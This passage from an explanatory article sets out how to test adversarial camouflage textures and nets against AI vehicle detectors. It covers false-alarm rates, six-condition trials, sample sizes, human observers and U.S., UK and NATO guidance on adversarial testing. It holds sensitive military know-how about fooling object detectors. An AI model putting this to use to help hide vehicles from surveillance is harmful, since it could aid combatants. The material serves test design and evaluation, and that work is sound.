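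Even a low error rate could cause many false alarms there. Suppose one vehicle in 1,001 is a striped military truck, and the retrained detector finds 90% of such trucks but wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. It would average 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones per 1,001 vehicles, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct. An operator would have to reject the rest, which takes time and risks a terrible mistake.

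### Would different patterns on every truck help?

Giving each truck its own pattern would prevent a detector from simply memorizing one design. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for developers to overcome an endless supply of dazzle patterns. He also reports Moore's argument that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on the problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

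Van Etten's results suggest that variety alone does not hide patches from a detector trained to find them. He trained a patch detector on ten patches, and it found 12 of 14 others almost as well. He had made all of them with the same software and largely against the same detector, so they probably shared features that the patch detector could learn. If a designer optimizes 100 textures in the same way, a detector trained on some of them may find the others too, even if they all look different to a person.

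The two patches that escaped show that a detector can still miss a sufficiently different pattern. Van Etten thinks they escaped because they were black and white, while the training patches were in colour. But two of the training patches have "gray" in their names, so there may be another explanation. The result doesn't show how different a new pattern must be, and a designer who could not test it against the enemy's software would have to guess.

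Developers could also respond by training the detector on trucks painted in hundreds of random patterns. Paint would then be an unreliable cue, so the network would have to rely more on the cab, the wheels and the overall shape. Stripes or a new texture would probably have little effect on such a detector, but a net that hid the truck's outline could become more useful.

Varying hand-painted stripes takes little effort, since no two trucks come out exactly alike. Each new optimized texture would need its own computation and its own stencils or printed film. Restricting every pattern to camouflage colours would also limit how much the patterns could differ.

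Even a short-lived pattern can justify a few tins of paint if it saves some trucks or takes up Ukrainian programmers' time. Marijan sees the stripes this way, as part of a war of attrition in which each side gains small advantages and forces the other to adapt. This reasoning is harder to apply to an optimized wrap that takes a week to make and fit, because the enemy's next software update could make the wrap useless before the rest of the fleet has one.

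## How should a trial measure added concealment?

Testers can measure added concealment by comparing photographs of the same vehicle in six conditions. They photograph it in the army's standard camouflage paint, a control pattern and an adversarial texture, each with and without a net. The control pattern separates the effect of optimization from the effect of any unfamiliar paint job.

### Six conditions

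The figures below are invented. They give the chance that a detector finds the vehicle from one particular distance.

| | Standard paint | Control pattern | Adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No net | 90% | 78% | 40% |
| Net | 30% | 29% | 28% |

The conventional measures here are the net and the standard paint, and the texture replaces the paint. Added concealment is therefore 30% − 28%, or 2 percentage points.

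On the bare vehicle, the same texture lowers the chance of detection by 50 percentage points. Novelty accounts for 12 points (90% − 78%) and optimization for 38 (78% − 40%). Under the net, novelty and optimization contribute one point each. An army that tested only bare vehicles would therefore expect a 50-point gain from the texture but get only 2 points on vehicles under nets. A net over standard paint also hides the vehicle better than the texture without a net, with a 30% chance of detection compared with 40%.

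The gain may disappear because the net hides the texture, or because the net already prevents most of the detections that the texture would have prevented. These figures do not show which. To find out, testers could move the camera closer until the detector finds the netted vehicle in standard paint about 80% of the time. That leaves plenty of detections for the texture to prevent, so if the texture still does not reduce them, the net is probably hiding it.

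If the texture instead raised the chance of detection under the net to 35%, added concealment would be −5 points.

### Preparing the vehicles and nets

All three designs, including the standard camouflage, should be on the same matte film. Otherwise a difference in gloss or emissivity between film and paint could be mistaken for an effect of the pattern.

Testers could avoid the changes in lighting in Di and colleagues' trial by using three vehicles of the same model, one in each design, and photographing them in the same spot within an hour or so. Swapping the films between vehicles halfway through the trial would even out differences between the vehicles, such as a hotter engine. These matched photographs would also improve on the unmatched web photographs that Stein and colleagues used.

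The crew should rehang the net at every site, because a chance fold could cover the most important part of the pattern. The trial also needs several control layouts and several textures, because even many photographs of one wrap can't show whether it was unusually good.

Karli and colleagues recommend measuring nets in the laboratory, where instruments can control the conditions, before testing them in the field. Publishing those measurements with the trial would help other armies judge whether its results apply to their nets.

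If the product is a printed net, the trial should use three nets that differ only in the design on their outer faces, each placed over a vehicle in standard paint.

### Distance, light and movement

Armies have long tested camouflage with human observers, and much of their method also suits detectors. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Camouflage Performance Testing Using Observers* (2016) lists terrain, lighting, weather and viewing angle among the critical factors. It advises testers to include distances at which all, half and none of the observers detect the target. The table shows why, using the document's made-up percentages of correct detections for three camouflaged items.

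| Distance | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 m | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 m | 30 | 95 | 87 |
| 350 m | 15 | 87 | 46 |
| 450 m | 4 | 76 | 30 |

At 50 metres the three items look equally poor, but at 250 metres item 1 is far better than the others. Testers usually summarize such a curve with R50, the distance at which half the observers detect the target. Here the 95% confidence interval for R50 is 184 to 238 metres for item 1 and 307 to 411 metres for item 3. Testers could draw the same curve for a detector in each of the six conditions and express added concealment in metres.

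Light can change the ranking of textures, so a trial held only in normal light can miss a large difference between them. Lou and colleagues photographed a 1:24 model car in several textures under strong, normal and low light. In normal light, YOLOv3's average precision was 0.23 with the GCAC texture and 0.24 with ACTIVE. In low light, it was 0.82 with GCAC and 0.40 with ACTIVE.

The Army's procedure notes that cheap drones have made the vertical viewing angle important and that some now carry thermal sensors, but it does not cover collecting data from elevated positions. A trial of adversarial textures needs images from above because a camera on the ground captures little of a vehicle's roof. Testers should record visible, thermal and radar images at the same time. They can then report each band separately and calculate how often any one sensor, or any two, would have detected the vehicle.

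A static net has to come off before the vehicle drives away, so moving runs should compare the three designs on the bare vehicle and under a fitted cover that stays on. The main outcome is whether the tracking software raises an alarm during a pass, so each pass counts once, however many frames it contains.

A stationary trial would need 480 photographs per condition, or 2,880 across six conditions, to cover every combination of five distances, four sides of the vehicle, two camera heights, three kinds of light and four backgrounds.

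### How many photographs are enough?

To tell a miss rate of *p*₁ from one of *p*₂, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent photographs. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that does exist. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 photographs per condition and nearly 2,600 for all six.

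| Rates to tell apart | Photographs per condition |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
| 28% and 30% | 8,100 |

The last row shows the invented example's comparison under the net. With 430 photographs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for that 2-point gain would run from about −4 to +8 points. This result would make a 10-point gain very unlikely, though it could not prove that the texture adds nothing. The buyer should decide before the trial what gain would be worth paying for, because that determines how many photographs to take.

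Neighbouring video frames are not independent photographs. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames. If the detector's results on them have a correlation of 0.9, they carry about as much information as 1.1 independent pictures, by the formula given earlier for related detectors. The 480 photographs in the plan above have a milder form of this problem because they come from only four backgrounds. Taking 12 photographs at each of 40 sites would give much better evidence of how the texture performs in a new landscape. Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 pictures of each texture, but all of them showed a small model car.

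Matching the photographs in pairs can reduce the number needed. Suppose testers photograph the vehicle in standard paint and in the texture from the same spot, in the same light. The detector misses both vehicles in 4% of the pairs, only the textured one in 6% and only the painted one in 1%. The miss rates are again 10% and 5%, but about 220 pairs are enough to tell them apart because a difficult scene affects both photographs.

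Small tests can produce impressive percentages. In the small projector test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, the attack succeeded in 100% of the pictures. Even if a detector missed the vehicle in all ten of ten independent trials, its true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

Testers should also name their main comparison in advance. Five detectors and three sensor bands give 15 comparisons. If these were independent and the texture had no effect, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked statistically significant.

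### Detectors the designers have not seen

The designers should hand over the finished texture before they learn which detectors the testers will use. At a minimum, the set should include:

- the surrogate, to check that the texture works at all;
- several networks of different types that the designers did not use;
- a detector fine-tuned on military vehicles, some of them under nets;
- a copy of that detector retrained on photographs of the texture.

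The retraining photographs must come from other sites, or the detector could memorize the background. Testers should also try the retrained detector on a new texture made by the same method, to see whether it restores the effect.

Each detector needs a fixed confidence threshold, which testers can set using photographs that contain no vehicle. They might allow one false alarm per 100 empty photographs and keep that threshold for all six conditions. Setting it accurately takes many empty photographs, because ten false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. Testers have to set the threshold again after retraining, because a detector that finds more textured trucks may also raise more false alarms.

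Some of the scenes without a vehicle should contain a net over a bare frame. A detector trained on netted vehicles may report a net alone as a vehicle, which would make it easy to fool with decoys. Any box that overlaps the real vehicle should count as a detection, even if it covers only half the hull or has the wrong label. Testers can report wrong labels separately.

### Human observers

The trial needs human observers, since even Van der Burg and colleagues found that detectors' results only partly matched those of humans. In the most realistic method the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command describes, observers walk towards the vehicle one at a time until they detect it. This takes so long that the weather can change between runs.

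A faster method puts up to 24 observers in separate booths facing the same landscape. Blinds block their view while the crew moves the vehicle. The observers then have a minute or two to search, and they point a sight at anything they find. The sight records its direction to within 0.045 degrees, or about 80 centimetres at one kilometre, so testers can tell whether an observer found the vehicle or mistook a nearby bush for it.

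Testing with photographs on a computer screen costs even less. Observers click where they think the target is, and software records the time and whether the click was correct. The Army warns that detection distances measured this way will almost certainly differ from those in the field, but considers the method good enough for comparing one camouflage with another. The method also lets testers show people the same pictures that the detectors processed.

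People remember where they last saw a target, so a trial could use six groups of observers and show each group a given scene in only one of the six conditions. The groups could swap conditions from scene to scene. The Army also includes scenes with no target, so observers cannot assume there is always something to find.

Observers should practise with all three designs first. According to the Army, NATO's guidelines on camouflage trials report that practice matters a great deal, while military experience has not consistently had a major effect on detection distance. Practice is also realistic, because an enemy would soon see photographs of a new texture.

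Averaging only the successful search times can make excellent camouflage look useless, because it leaves out observers who never find the vehicle. If one person finds it in five seconds and nine never do, the average is five seconds. Testers should instead report the share of observers who have found the vehicle after 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

In a quicker test, people rate from 1 to 100 how well the target blends in. The Army regards these ratings as more subjective and warns that observers who recognize a pattern may be biased for or against it. Such bias would be hard to avoid with a vivid adversarial texture.

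One more group should search with the detector's boxes on the screen, since many operators will work that way and separate tests of people and software would not show how the two affect each other. A texture that fools the detector might also make an operator who trusts the detector slower to notice the vehicle. Or it might catch the operator's eye and lead them to correct the detector's mistake.

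### What official guidance requires

Official guidance on adversarial testing covers the AI that armies buy, not the camouflage on their vehicles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI. It also requires independent test data that the developers never see, on the same principle as hiding the detectors from a texture's designers. But the manual does not require a trial with painted vehicles, so a programme could perhaps meet the evasion requirement with edited images alone.

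Two U.S. Department of Defense guidebooks cover earlier stages of development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalize because models can be sensitive to small changes in their input and developers change them quickly. A result from the six-condition trial would therefore apply to one version of a detector, and testers would have to repeat at least part of the trial after an update. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods.

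The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires security analyses to consider misleading inputs that cause an AI to give a wrong answer. After an update, tests must cover the system's existing behaviour as well as the new. For a detector retrained on striped trucks, this would mean checking that it still finds plain ones. The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

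According to Lawfare, NATO's revised AI strategy aims for a verifiable framework for testing and evaluating all AI systems. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends specific tests of adversarial attacks, along with independent "red teams", groups that play the enemy. A red team could design the texture for a detector trial, so that the detector's developer cannot choose one that is easy to detect.

### What the two kinds of buyer would learn

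A buyer of camouflage should look first at the conditions with a net, because they show what the texture adds to equipment the army already has. In the invented example, the 2-point gain with a net would hardly justify wrapping a fleet. If vehicles often have to move without nets, the 50-point gain on the bare vehicle matters, provided it also appears on unfamiliar detectors and remains after retraining. If the control pattern does nearly as well as the texture, soldiers could paint that pattern by hand and get most of the benefit for much less money.

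A buyer of detectors would use the same results to find weaknesses. The detector in the example finds 40% of the bare textured vehicles but only 30% of vehicles in standard paint under an ordinary net. Training it on netted vehicles should probably come first, since an enemy can put up a net without knowing anything about the detector. For the same reason, poor results on the control pattern would be more alarming than poor results on the texture.

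The two buyers also need different results from the white-box test. The Department of Defense manual tells programme managers to give testers access to training data and model specifications, and advises seeking the trained parameters in contracts. A detector's buyer can therefore commission a texture optimized against the exact network and learn how badly the detector might fail if an enemy obtained a copy. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies expect the U.S. Air Force to depend on cyber defences that stop attackers from accessing its data or querying its models. If those defences failed, the white-box result would become realistic.

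A camouflage buyer needs results on detectors the texture was not optimized against, because the buyer usually has no access to the enemy's detector. Lou and colleagues' texture lowered average precision (AP) on their model car from 0.91 to 0.28, but that test used only YOLOv3, the detector they had optimized the texture against.

Testers should report a texture's results against the surrogate detector used to design it separately from its results against unfamiliar detectors. If the surrogate missed 95% of vehicles and an unfamiliar detector missed 15%, the average of 55% would mislead buyers concerned with either one. Beside each result, testers should state what the designers knew about the detector and whether they could test patterns on it.
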